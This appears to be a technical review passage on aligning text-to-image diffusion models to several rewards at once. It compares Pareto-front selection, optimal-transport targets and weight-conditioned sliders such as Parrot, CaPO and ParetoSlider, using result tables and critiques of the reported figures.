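Images 1, 2 and 4 form the Pareto front, so non-dominated selection keeps them and discards the rest. Multiplying every aesthetic score by 100 wouldn't change the selection, because dominance depends only on which score is higher. Unequal spreads between the rewards therefore can't affect which images are kept.

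However, dominance ignores the size of each gap. Image 4 has poor lettering but stays on the front because its aesthetic score is 0.1 higher than image 2's, which could be scorer error. Apart from ties, the best image on any reward is always on the front, even if the reward is a random number.

Selection also becomes less strict with more rewards. If the rewards' scores for 24 images are unrelated, on average 16% of the images are non-dominated with two rewards, 33% with three, 52% with four and 68% with five. Apart from ties, adding a reward never removes an image from the front, so a useless reward only adds images to it.

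*Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied this selection to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with four rewards measuring beauty, human preference, match to the prompt and positive emotion. In batches of 256 images, 20% to 30% were non-dominated. Four unrelated rewards would leave about 17% non-dominated, so chance could account for much of this selection. Dominated images got a reward of zero and had no effect on the update.

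Parrot's selection of images does not depend on the scale of each reward, but its update multiplies each selected image's contribution by its raw score. A reward that ran from 0 to 100 would have 100 times the influence it would have on a scale from 0 to 1.

Lee and colleagues also trained a language model that expands short prompts. The table separates its effect from that of tuning the image generator.

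| Model | Match to prompt | Beauty | Human preference | Positive emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.232 | 0.576 | 0.193 | 0.301 |
| Equal weighted sum | 0.234 | 0.581 | 0.193 | 0.301 |
| Parrot, image generator only | 0.251 | 0.707 | 0.334 | 0.305 |
| Parrot with prompt expansion | 0.167 | 0.740 | 0.341 | 0.313 |

The weighted sum hardly changed any score. If it had only neglected some rewards, the others should still have improved, so this baseline seems to have had a more general problem. It used a different training method, DPOK, and the table doesn't include Parrot without selection. Lee and colleagues compare Parrot with and without selection in plots and sample images, where selection gave better-balanced scores. Prompt expansion made the pictures more attractive but less faithful to the original request.

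### Pairs and groups from several fronts

Removing the front and repeating the selection gives a second front, which contains images 3 and 5 in the example. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization* (CaPO), the preference-pair method that generates 16 images per prompt, uses such fronts to choose training pairs. It first converts each reward into win rates, so it handles differences in scale separately from selection. Golan and colleagues describe CaPO as combining the competing rewards within a single DPO objective.

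A preferred image taken from a better front doesn't necessarily beat the rejected one on every reward. In the example, an image from the first front can be paired with one from the second in six ways, and the preferred image wins on both legibility and beauty in only three of them. Image 1, for instance, has far more legible lettering than image 5 but a lower aesthetic score. Requiring dominance within each pair would remove this conflict but leave fewer pairs.

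Fan and colleagues sort images in a similar way but train with GRPO. They drop the images in the middle, whose signals they consider ambiguous. Compared with the fixed sum, selection alone slightly lowered the HPSv2.1 score but produced fully correct text more often.

### Different ceilings for different prompts

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, use the front as a target. They start from the observation that prompts differ in how high a reward can go. Some training methods minimise a loss of the form

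$$C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

with the same constant $C$ for every prompt. Ba and colleagues argue that when $C$ is above what good images for a prompt can score, training pushes the model to exploit the reward.

The difficulty is that the loss has no stopping point, and a target for each prompt can provide one. The constant $C$ can't cause this difficulty because its gradient is zero, so changing it from 1 to 1,000 would leave every update the same.

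To set the targets, Ba and colleagues generate 50 images per prompt before training and keep the non-dominated scores. They then use optimal transport to match new images to these targets so that the total squared distance between the scores is as small as possible. Suppose the targets are (0.9, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7), and two new images score (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). Matching them in that order gives a squared distance of 0.08 for each pair, while swapping the targets gives 0.16 for each. The first image therefore moves towards the target that is strong on the first reward, and the second towards the more balanced one. The method backpropagates the total squared distance through the reward models and the last two denoising steps, as in DRaFT.

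Squared distance depends on scale, so the variance problem can return here. Ba and colleagues measured the spread of four rewards over 50 images for each of three prompts, in a run that already showed reward hacking. The standard deviation was 0.06 to 0.09 for ICT, which rates the match to the prompt, but only 0.0005 to 0.0009 for HP, which predicts human preference. CLIP and the human preference score HPS fell in between. With raw distances, HP would have almost no influence on the matching. HP still improved on 85% of images, so either the program rescales the scores or HP is much easier to raise.

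The equal-weight baseline is another reason not to predict from spread alone which reward will improve more. It raised HPS on 83% of images but ICT on only 51%, although ICT had roughly ten times the spread. This baseline follows the reward models' gradients directly and computes no advantages, so the effective-weight formula doesn't apply to it.

### Dropping unreliable rewards

Ba and colleagues also argue that weak reward models make reward hacking more likely. In their tests, CLIP predicted human choices 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP both 88%. Ba and several co-authors had developed ICT, HP and one of the two test datasets, so the comparison may favour those models. *Strong Reward Only*, which describes a framework of the same kind, likewise holds that adding rewards doesn't in itself prevent hacking and that the reliability of the reward models matters most.

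During training, GPT-4o inspected sample images every 100 steps. At step 200 it found oversaturated colours and vertical stripes, so it removed the HPS reward and returned to the checkpoint from step 100. At step 600 it removed the CLIP reward because textures were blurred and pixelated. From step 800, training used only the ICT and HP rewards and pulled each new image towards images in the current batch that dominated it.

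The table compares images from the tuned models with images from the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The weights in the second row are for ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS.

| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four rewards | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP only | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum, 2:3:2:3 | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Prompt-specific ceilings, no transport | 29.8% | 13.7% | 3.5% |
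| Precomputed fronts, all four rewards | 34.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Same, with weak rewards removed | 38.5% | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Full method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Removing weak rewards doubled the share of images that improved on all four, from 7.4% to 14.9%. Prompt-specific ceilings without optimal transport did little better than an ordinary weighted sum. The results don't include a weighted sum of ICT and HP alone, which would show how much the Pareto front adds once the weak rewards are gone.

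The 36.2% figure for training on HP alone also can't be right if all the percentages come from the same images. The paper reports that this model improved ICT on 52.5% of images and HP on 90.3%, so at least 42.7% must have improved on both. The full method's lead would then shrink from 12 percentage points to about five at most.

Human judges preferred the full method to the weighted sum in 79.6% of comparisons and to HP-only training in 61.3%. The study used 300 prompts, but all the reported percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 93. If each pair of methods was judged 93 times, the 61.3% figure has a margin of error of about ten points.

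### Letting the user set the weights

ParetoSlider, by Golan and colleagues, lets a developer leave the balance between rewards open by giving the image generator the weights as an extra input. For each prompt, the training program generates 24 images in three subgroups, each with its own randomly drawn weights, and compares images only within a subgroup. It sometimes puts all the weight on one reward so that the model trains enough on the extremes. The method is in effect normalise-then-sum with changing weights, since it standardises each reward, computes a DiffusionNFT loss for each, and adds the losses using the weights the model received.

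The user can then move a slider from photorealism to sketch without retraining, whereas a fixed-weight approach needs a full training run for every setting. The extra input adds about 7 million parameters, less than 0.5% of the model, and 0.7 minutes to a training epoch of 17.3 minutes.

Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023, offer a kind of control that takes less compute. The developer trains one model per reward and averages the models' parameters in the proportions the user wants. Diffusion Blend also uses one model per reward but combines their predictions at each denoising step. Golan and colleagues compared both methods with ParetoSlider, using scorers that were not used in training. Each cell gives photorealism and sketch scores.

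| Weight on photorealism | ParetoSlider | Diffusion Blend | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.62 / 0.14 | 0.56 / 0.15 | 0.59 / 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.15 | 0.38 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.11 / 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 0.09 / 0.20 |

ParetoSlider gives the best compromises. With a weight of 0.40 on photorealism, it beats Diffusion Blend's equal blend on both the photorealism and sketch scores, and it matches the equal soup's sketch score with more than twice the photorealism. Averaging parameters, as the soup does, changes the style abruptly, and most of the photorealism disappears between weights of 0.70 and 0.55.

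The hypervolumes were 0.024 for ParetoSlider, 0.010 for rewarded soups and 0.007 for five separately trained fixed-weight models. ParetoSlider also ranked first with three other pairs of scorers. The size of its lead depends heavily on the reference point. If we measure from zero, using the paper's rounded average scores, ParetoSlider's hypervolume is only about 15% larger than the fixed-weight models'.

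The fixed-weight models were also trained on rewards that were summed before being standardised, so they differ from the adjustable model in both conditioning and standardisation. Conditioning on the weights is not enough by itself, since the adjustable model collapsed towards photorealism when its rewards were summed first. Five fixed-weight models trained on separately standardised rewards would show what conditioning adds, but the paper doesn't include them.

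Rewriting the prompt to ask for a photograph, a sketch or a blend gave a hypervolume of 0.011, higher than rewarded soups or the fixed-weight models. It also scored higher than ParetoSlider on beauty (0.594 against 0.568) and on match to the prompt (0.278 against 0.254). Training is more useful for qualities that are hard to request in words.

### A slider still uses a weighted sum

For any one slider setting, ParetoSlider minimises a linear sum of losses. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that such a sum can't generally reach the dents in a non-convex front, although a policy that can randomise freely has no dents in its average rewards. They therefore also tried a Chebyshev loss, which concentrates on whichever weighted loss is largest:

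$$\max_m\, \omega_m \mathcal{L}_m$$

Here $\omega_m$ is the user's weight on reward $m$. Minimizing the largest weighted loss can in principle select compromises that a weighted sum misses. The earlier example had a legible image, a pretty one and a compromise that scores 0.4 on both. If each loss is the distance from a perfect score of 1, then with equal weights of 0.5 the largest weighted loss is 0.5 for either extreme and 0.3 for the compromise, so the method selects the compromise.

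In training, a smoothed version of this loss did worse than the linear sum. The model jumped from one style to the other, with no real blend in between. Golan and colleagues suspect that the maximum switches too suddenly from one reward to the other.

The DiffusionNFT loss may also be a poor fit for the method. Its two terms are nearly equal while the current model is close to the old one, so an image has almost the same loss for every reward, whatever its scores. The largest weighted loss then usually comes from the reward with the larger weight, even if the other reward is further behind. If the smoothing is weak relative to the losses, moving the slider past the middle would switch training almost entirely from one reward to the other. A fairer test would apply the maximum to each reward's distance from its target.
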